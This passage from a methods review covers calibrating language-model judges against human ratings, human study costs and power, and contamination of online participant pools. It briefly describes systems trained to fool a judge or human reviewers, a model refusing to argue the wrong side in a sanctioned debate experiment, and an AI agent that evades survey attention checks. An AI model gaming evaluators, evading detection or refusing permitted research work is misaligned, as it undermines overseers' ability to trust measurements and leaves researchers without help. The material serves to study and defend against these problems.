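Her example has two strata of 500 items. The model predicts human ratings well in the first (R² = 0.8) and badly in the second (R² = 0.3), and the team again wants the precision that 200 human ratings would give. The most efficient plan has people rate 33 items from the first stratum and 61 from the second, for a total of 94. A poor plan can need twice as many ratings for the same precision. Rating 150 items from the first stratum and 45 from the second, for example, takes 195, because most of the ratings go to the stratum where the model was already reliable.

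The gain over rating the same share of every stratum is smaller, at about 8%, since that would take about 102 ratings. Kim finds savings of up to 12.9% when the two values of R² are 0.8 and 0.1, and barely 2% when they are 0.6 and 0.3. The best sampling rate rises only with the square root of 1 − R², so even a large difference in the judge's reliability justifies a fairly modest difference in rates. For many teams, the better reason to use strata is to find out where the judge fails. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise lets the judge's error rates vary between groups of items, since an average can hide a group on which the judge is poor.

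These figures are for an average over both strata. To make a claim about one stratum alone, such as medical questions, the team needs enough human ratings from that stratum.

### Every item needs a chance of being rated

Having people rate only the items on which the judge is unsure does not work as a way to measure the judge's errors, because the team never sees the errors the judge makes with confidence. Jain and colleagues sent uncertain items to people to get better verdicts on those items, and for that purpose it worked.

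Suppose a judge rates 1,000 answers and is confident about 800 of them. It wrongly passes 40 of the confident ones and 60 of the other 200, so the score it gives is 10 points too high. A team has people rate 100 of the uncertain answers, finds 30 errors, doubles that to estimate 60, and lowers the score by 6 points. The other 4 points come from errors in the confident answers, so the team wouldn't find them even if people rated all 200 uncertain ones.

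The solution is to give every item a known chance of human rating, which can be low but not zero. The team then divides each correction by that chance. If jᵢ is the judge's rating of item i, hᵢ is the human rating, πᵢ is the chance that item i goes to a person, and dᵢ is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't, the estimate is the average over all items of

jᵢ + (dᵢ ÷ πᵢ)(hᵢ − jᵢ).

With the same 100 ratings, the team could draw 50 uncertain answers, each with a 1 in 4 chance of selection, and 50 confident ones, each with a 1 in 16 chance. It would expect to find 15 errors among the uncertain answers, each counting as 4, and 2.5 among the confident ones, each counting as 16. That gives 60 errors and 40 errors, which add up to the full 100. Weighting can't account for items that had no chance of selection, because there would be no ratings to multiply.

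Each confident error the team finds counts as 16 in this plan, so the result depends heavily on whether it finds one, two or five. The team also has about a 7% chance of finding none. A team that cares most about confident errors should rate more than 50 confident answers, even if the formula for the cheapest plan gives a lower number.

Each item's chance of being selected also has to be known, so a computer should draw the items at random. If raters choose what to rate, or the team uses whatever ratings it already has, short and easy items will probably be over-represented to an unknown degree. With random selection, the estimate stays valid even if the model's ratings are poor. Kim considers this the design's main advantage, since the team controls the selection and does not have to be right about how the model's ratings relate to people's.

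### When the calibration sample comes from somewhere else

The less precise formula has an advantage when the mix of good and bad items in the calibration sample differs from the mix in the new data. This can happen when a team reuses a sample from an earlier study, or deliberately fills one with bad replies to learn how the judge handles them.

Suppose the judge that passed 80% of 1,000 replies was calibrated on an old sample in which people passed only half of the replies. With the same sensitivity and specificity as before, the judge passed 67.5% of that sample, 17.5 points more than people did. Prediction-powered inference subtracts this difference from 80% and gets 62.5%, about 10 points too low. The sensitivity and specificity formula still gives 72.7%, because q1 and q0 measure the judge's accuracy on each kind of item and don't depend on how many there are of each. Lee and colleagues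 recommend the formula for this reason. If the team chose how many items of each kind to include and knows the selection chances, weighting the items also solves the problem.

The protection works only if q1 and q0 stay the same, and a system trained against the judge will tend to change them. Suppose training teaches the system to write bad replies that the judge passes. The judge's specificity falls from 0.60 to 0.30, while people would still pass 72.7% of the replies. The judge now passes 88%. Corrected with the old error rates, the score is 87.6%, which looks like a 15-point rise in human approval when there has been none. Prediction-powered inference with the old sample would give 81%. Neither method detects the change, so each human checkpoint in a training run needs new ratings of the system's current output.

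Changes in length or style can have the same effect without any training against the judge. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long replies and then combining the corrected scores. This deals only with differences the team has thought of, and it leaves fewer human ratings for each group.

### A weak judge can save at most half

How many human ratings a model judge can save depends on how good it is compared with the system it judges. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, for yes-or-no scores, R² cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the true scores no more often than the system earns a passing score. In that case, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human ratings by more than half, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

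Suppose, for example, that a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and that its judge also gives 100 wrong verdicts. In the best case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers, and its errors are 100 right answers that it also rejects. Half of its rejections are then false alarms. R² is 0.44, so the team still needs 56 human ratings for every 100 it would have needed without the judge. In the worst case, the judge's 100 errors are all on the system's 100 wrong answers. It then accepts every answer, so its verdicts provide no information, even though 90% of them are correct.

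The uncorrected scores of such a judge can even rank systems in reverse order. Suppose a judge answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and two systems answer all of those correctly plus some that the judge gets wrong, for totals of 85% and 95%. Marked against the judge's answers, the weaker system scores 95% and the stronger one 85%, because every question that a system gets right and the judge gets wrong counts as a mistake.

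This is the normal case in scalable oversight, where the judge is meant to be weaker than the system. When Dorner and colleagues tested models of the time on two standard benchmarks, the best possible reduction in human ratings was usually well below half. It exceeded half only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. A larger reduction is possible if judging is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could in principle cut the number of human ratings needed to a quarter.

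The limit also covers experiments that measure how accurately people judge. In the debate study with the science fiction stories, people were right 88% of the time with debate and the model judge 76%. That 12-point gap means they agreed on at most 88% of verdicts, so the proof applies to that judge. At best, if the model was right only where people were right, it could have reduced the number of human judgements by 43% for debate and 33% for consultancy, so most of the test's 953 judgements would still have been needed. This calculation is rough because it treats the two sets of verdicts as covering the same questions.

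A saving of a third or more is still worthwhile when each judgement takes nine minutes and uses up a story, but it is much smaller than the saving from replacing people altogether.

### What these raters would say

All these methods treat the human ratings as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements, and Kim assumes one rating per item from a reliable rater. Real raters disagree, and the consequences depend on why they disagree.

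If raters are merely inconsistent, the estimate stays unbiased but takes more ratings to reach the same precision. When 40% of the variation in ratings is random, a judge can predict at most the other 60%, so R² can't exceed 0.6 and the floor can't fall below 40% of n*. Averaging several ratings per item reduces the noise but also changes what the team is measuring, because a majority of several people is often more accurate than one person. A team that wants to know how a single reviewer would perform should therefore calibrate against single verdicts.

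Lasting differences between raters are harder to handle. If five people supply all 100 ratings and one of them is very strict, the result partly reflects that person's strictness, and an interval that treats the ratings as 100 independent opinions will be too narrow. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to evaluate models on executive decisions, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that the benchmark becomes harder to extend to newer models as the original experts become unavailable. A calibration sample has the same weakness, since ratings from a new group measure the judge against a different standard.

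Correcting a judge for a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, can make it less accurate, and a team needs human ratings to tell whether it will. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), removing the judge's preference for length made it worse at finding the SummEval news summaries that people rated highest, because people had also given longer summaries higher scores. The same adjustment helped on LLMBar, where longer answers don't get better human labels.

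But people's preference for longer summaries may be a bias, and calibration would preserve it. A perfectly calibrated judge reproduces the average verdict of the people it was calibrated against, including their mistakes. In the study by Wen and colleagues, students accepted nearly half of the faulty programs from a model trained to write programs that people were likely to approve. If a model judge ran thorough tests and rejected every one of those faulty programs, correcting it against the students would replace an accurate score with an inflated one. That correction would help a team estimate how often reviewers would be fooled, but it would mislead a team that wants to know how many programs work.

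Because the calibration sample is small, a team that wants the truth can put much more effort into each item, for example by giving experts an hour where ordinary raters get five minutes. The corrected score then estimates what those experts would say after an hour, which is probably closer to the truth but may still be wrong. If some items have known answers, the team can check how often the raters get those wrong before using their ratings to correct the judge.

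## What do human participants cost, and what spoils their data?

An expert who spends an hour on an item costs many times as much as a crowdworker who spends five minutes, so a team planning a human test needs to know prices as well as sample sizes. Most recent studies recruit through online platforms such as Prolific, which keep a pool of paid research participants.

### Pay, time and exclusions

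The table compares four online studies. Liu and colleagues had each participant judge one detective-story debate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, collected human ratings of sentences to test model judges against. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy to find out how many respondents used a language model. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested whether people adopt the biases of an AI system that helps them.

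| Study | Pay | Hourly rate | People excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | $4.50 for 15 minutes, plus $0.50 for the right answer | $18 | 31 of 400 |
| Xu and Malkin | $1.25 for 5 minutes | $15 | |
| Vaugrante and Hagendorff | By the hour | £9.95 | |
| *Warning people about the risk of AI error* | £1.30 for about 13 minutes | £6 | 11 of 254 |

People with particular skills cost more. The freelancers who did online research for Recchia and colleagues cost roughly $50 an hour, and the canvassers in the persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues cost £140 an hour.

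Even at low hourly rates, costs add up when each item needs several ratings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had 600 sentences rated for sentiment by 10 people each and another 600 rated for toxicity by 15 each, for a total of 15,000 ratings. Jain and colleagues recruited 475 participants for 800 hours of fact-checking. The participants checked about 25 sentences an hour and produced roughly 20,000 ratings, but the team used only the first 28 from each person so that fast raters would not dominate, which left about 10,500. At £9.95 an hour, 800 hours would cost about £8,000, nearly half of it for ratings the team didn't use.

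Exclusions can also distort a comparison. Liu and colleagues excluded people who read the debate at more than 400 words a minute or later failed a question about the story. These rules are sensible, but they depend on what participants did after seeing their version of the debate. If one version is duller, more of its readers will skim and be excluded, and the remaining groups will no longer be alike. A team can reduce this risk by basing exclusions on a practice item that is the same for everyone. Either way, it should report exclusions for each condition.

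### How many people does a comparison need?

A study's *power* is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If each person gives one verdict, and the true accuracies under two protocols are p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed per condition is about

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

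The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for 80% power. To tell 60% accuracy from 70%, a team needs 7.84 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01, or about 353 people per condition. At $4.50 per person, base pay for two conditions is about $3,200. Telling 60% from 65% takes about 1,466 people per condition, or about $13,200 for both, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample.

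The actual cost is higher. If the team loses participants at the same rate as Liu's, it has to recruit 766 people to keep 706. Paying all 766, with a $0.50 bonus for the 65% who answer correctly, costs about $3,700. Platforms also charge a fee. If the fee were a third of that amount, the total would be about $4,900.

It seems cheaper to ask each person for ten verdicts, since the team then recruits a tenth as many people. But ten verdicts from one person contain less information than ten from different people, because someone who is gullible or careless on one item tends to be so on the next. The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, measures how alike two verdicts from the same person are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than verdicts from different people and 1 if they are always the same. When each person gives m verdicts, the number of verdicts needed grows by the *design effect*:

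1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

If each participant gives ten verdicts and the ICC is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the ten verdicts are worth about 5.3 independent ones. With an ICC of 0.3, they are worth only 2.7. The same arithmetic reduced 100 simulated participants to little more than one. At an ICC of 0.1, no number of verdicts from one person is worth more than ten from different people.

Collecting several verdicts from each person can still cost less when people need training. In the example with a design effect of 1.9, the team needs about 1,340 verdicts instead of 706, and the pay for judging nearly doubles, from $3,200 to $6,000. But the team needs only about 135 people. If each of them first spends five paid hours in training at $18 an hour, training and judging together cost about $18,000, compared with $67,000 for 706 people who get the same training and judge once each.

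These figures assume that each person sees only one protocol. If each person judges under both, their general gullibility affects both scores and mostly cancels when the team subtracts one from the other. The team then has to vary which protocol comes first, since people may improve with practice or tire.

The formula also applies to questions. Liu's 369 participants judged versions of just four stories, about 92 people to a story. If verdicts on the same story had a correlation of 0.1, those 369 verdicts would measure people's accuracy on detective stories in general about as precisely as 36 verdicts on different stories. This affected the main result less, because every manipulation appeared on both sides of every story, so differences in difficulty between stories largely cancelled out. A team with money for more participants should first check whether it would learn more by writing more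 questions.

### The costs that are not pay

Researchers have to build an interface for human judges. Liu's participants filled in a questionnaire, passed a check on the instructions and did a practice round with feedback. The site then showed them the debate one turn at a time, with a minimum viewing time for each, and unlocked the verdict only after they had marked every turn as read. These steps are unnecessary with a model judge. Human judges may also need training, which took two weeks in the debate study with the science fiction stories.

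Universities require approval from an ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) before researchers recruit anyone. The committee reads the consent form, which has to tell people what the study will record. A team that wants to check typing patterns for signs of AI use, one of the defences described below, therefore has to decide this before the review. Xu and Malkin told participants that they would record IP addresses, typing, clicks and mouse movements. They also paid everyone, including people they suspected of using a language model, because they could not prove who had used one and withholding pay would have punished some people wrongly. In debate studies, the committee also has to consider that researchers deliberately expose people to arguments for false answers, and participants should learn the truth afterwards.

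Once people have practised a task, they can no longer serve as fresh participants. Jain and colleagues let each fact-checker join only one of their ten groups, so that experience with one display could not affect ratings made with another. They also launched all the versions in a round at the same time.

Delay is also a problem, because the models change while the team waits. Xu and Malkin finished collecting data in August 2025, and every major provider released new models before they finished their analysis. A study that takes eleven weeks, as the final human test of debate did, may produce precise results about a debater that is no longer in use.

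### A study that stopped after two pilots

A project at New York University shows how an experiment can fail before the main study begins, and how a small pilot limits the loss. In the earlier debate studies, judges lacked only a text that the debaters had read. The NYU team wanted judges who lacked a skill, so it put questions about code to people who could not program. Each question showed a short function, an input and two possible outputs. One output was correct, and GPT-4 had written the other to look plausible. The judge picked an output after a debate or a consultancy, and could also search the web.

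Consultancy was partly a check on the set-up. The experiment was meant to imitate AI systems that can deceive people who know much less than they do. If a consultant arguing for the wrong output could not fool a non-programmer, the experiment had failed to imitate such systems, and debate had no deception to prevent.

Each of the two pilots had five judges, and each judge did two debates and two consultancies, for a total of 40 sessions. The judges had worked on the study by Khan and colleagues, so they needed little instruction. In the first pilot, GPT-4-Turbo argued about fairly easy problems and could not make a competent case for the wrong output. For the second, the team chose harder problems and switched to Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help when a prompt hinted at lying, so the team had to delete every instruction to mislead. The team also gave the dishonest side a falsified step-by-step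 record of the program running, but this had little effect. On the harder problems, both honest and dishonest debaters made too many mistakes for the debates to be a fair test.

The team dropped the project in that form. Judges had done so well with consultancy that the team considered the setting an invalid test, so it did not count the result as evidence against debate. Continuing would have required a model trained to argue persuasively for wrong answers, which was more work than the team wanted to take on. Judges also hardly used the web search, averaging less than one site visit per session, so the main study might have needed different instructions or different people.

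The team could have found some of these faults without any participants. A researcher who can program would notice weak arguments and refusals by reading transcripts, and the team had already seen that the honest and dishonest sides differed in style and formatting. The pilots also showed that non-programmers saw through the false cases. A model judge that reads code could not have shown this, because it would have rejected those cases for reasons unavailable to the participants. The estimate was rough because it came from only about ten dishonest consultancies, but it was enough to stop the team from paying for hundreds of sessions. Current models make far fewer programming mistakes, so the harder problems probably cause less trouble now, but refusals may not have become less of a problem.

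### Participants who ask a language model

A human study also fails if the participants pass the work to a model. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who get help with some answers from people who hand the whole study to an automated agent.

Evidence of the milder practice dates from June 2023. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older crowdwork platform, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that workers had used a model for 33% to 46% of the summaries, based on a classifier trained to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's. The estimate rests on only 46 summaries, and summarising is an especially tempting task to hand over because it is laborious for people and easy for a model.

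The next month, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested defences by randomly assigning 720 Prolific workers to nine versions of the same task (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). With no defence, the classifier estimated model use at 28%. This fell to 16% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use a model and showed them the abstract as an image, so they could not copy the text. Asking workers to use their own words, without mentioning models, made little difference. Self-reports were also unreliable. Of 31 workers who had finished implausibly fast or pasted in traces of ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted using it.

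These defences had side effects. People who complied with the direct request wrote summaries that kept fewer of the essential keywords. Disabling pasting also removes one of the best signs of model use, because the team can no longer see who pasted.

Two years later, the choice of platform mattered more than any of the defences. Xu and Malkin suspected model use in fewer than 10% of responses on Prolific and more than 80% on MTurk. When they asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no suspected cases, but the rate there was already so low that chance might explain the drop. Disabling copy and paste on MTurk lowered the quality of the answers. They inferred model use from signs such as pasting and could not confirm who had used a model.

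These studies concern written answers. A verdict on a debate is a single click, so there is no text to run a classifier on. But a participant who wants a chatbot's opinion has to give it the transcript, so the team can log copying or show the transcript as an image. The team can also ask for a typed reason and record the keystrokes, though a participant can still photograph the screen.

### Automated respondents

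Agents that complete a whole survey are a newer problem. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one from OpenAI's o4-mini model and a prompt of about 500 words. It keeps to an invented identity, remembers its earlier answers, waits as long as a person would need to read the page, and makes occasional typos. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. In one question, the instructions were for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. It could also guess what the researcher hoped to find and give answers that confirmed it, which would harm an experiment more than random answers would.

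Westwood showed that such an agent can work, but not that many exist. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that his agent only completed surveys it had been given. On a platform like Prolific, it would also need a credible account and a history that raised no suspicion. The objection is sound, though one co-author works for Prolific and another has advised the company. A Prolific-funded preprint, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. Westwood points out that outsiders can't check these figures because Prolific has not given them its detection tool.

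The best evidence comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, because they first tried their tests for AI agents on 211 people who took the survey in person. This exposed several bad tests. More than 16% of these people failed some of them, so a researcher using those tests online would have mistaken ordinary participants for machines. The five tests that worked well, out of twelve, were a check for unnatural typing, questions that a model can answer and most people can't, two instructions hidden in transparent text that only software would read, and a score for behaviour on the page from Google's reCAPTCHA service.

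| Who took the survey | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People in person | 2.4% |
| Commercial agents with simple instructions | 100% |
| ChatGPT Atlas with detailed instructions and a person's help | 66.7% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

The formula that corrects a model judge's pass rate can also estimate the share of agents among online participants. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, the share is (0.060 − 0.024) ÷ 0.976, or about 4%, on Prolific and about 40% on MTurk. Both estimates are rough because Prolific's failure rate was not significantly different from that of the people tested in person, and people online may fail for other reasons, such as looking up an answer.

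One expert who knew all the tests built an agent that passed the four it tried. The agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so using it would lose money. But a study that pays experts $50 an hour offers a much larger reward. Agents whose designers did not know the tests failed every time, which is a good reason to change the tests between studies.

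Zhang and colleagues warn that their tests may miss people who use a model for only some of their answers. Carelessness and fraud by people also remain common. *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life* excluded 69 of 509 participants on CloudResearch Connect because they did not type one highlighted word exactly as shown. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research that traced apparent bots to people in other countries who spoke little English and filled in surveys for money. A typing check will remove many of these people, but an agent like Westwood's would probably pass it.

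The surest defence is to watch people take part, in a laboratory or on a video call. Rilla and colleagues rate live sessions as the strongest form of verification but note that they take a lot of staff time. That may be practical for a calibration sample of 100 items.

### When human data contain model judgments

Contamination does particular harm to a study meant to check a model judge. Suppose a share c of the participants pass their debates to a chatbot that judges much as the model judge does. The lead that the study measures for debate is then

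(1 − c) × the lead among people + c × the lead with the model.

When participants use a chatbot to answer, the study's result moves towards the model judge's result, which the team is trying to check. In an invented example, people do 5 points better with consultancy, while the model does 20 points better with debate. If 6% of participants use a chatbot, the study finds consultancy 3.5 points ahead, so the order is still right. At 20%, the two protocols appear equal. At 41%, debate appears about 5 points ahead, and the team wrongly reports that human participants have confirmed the model judge's finding.

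A contaminated calibration sample has a similar effect. When some of the "human" ratings come from a model, the judge seems to predict people better than it does, and the team concludes that it needs fewer human ratings than it does. Contamination can also differ between conditions if people are more likely to give a long debate to a model than a short one. Xu and Malkin found that doubling a survey from five minutes to ten had little effect, but they compared only two groups of 50 people, and reading a debate is harder than answering a survey.

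### Is the study worth its price?

A human study is worth paying for if it could change a decision that matters. Let C be its full cost, L the loss from acting on a wrong conclusion, and s the chance that the study would reveal the mistake. The study pays for itself if the chance that people would reverse the model judge's result is more than

C ÷ (s × L).

Suppose a study has 80% power and costs $30,000, with $25,000 for staff time and the interface and $5,000 for participants. If a company is about to spend $5 million training a system with the winning protocol, and would waste it all if that protocol were worse for people, the study is worth running when the chance of such a reversal exceeds 0.75%. If a researcher would use the result only to choose which prompt to try next week, and a wrong choice would cost $5,000, the study isn't worth running, however likely a reversal is.

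A team can often tell whether the chance of a reversal is above or below the threshold, even though nobody can state it exactly. A 3-point lead with one model judge is easier to overturn than a 22-point lead with several. A reversal is also more likely if the team trained the debaters against the judge. The loss from a wrong conclusion is harder to estimate when that conclusion supports a claim that people can safely supervise a system, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

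Cutting the number of participants is usually a poor way to save money. With 50 people per condition instead of 353, the study in the example would cost about $25,700 instead of $30,000, but its power to detect a difference between 60% and 70% accuracy would fall from 80% to 18%. The minimum chance of a reversal that would justify the study would rise from 0.75% to nearly 3%.
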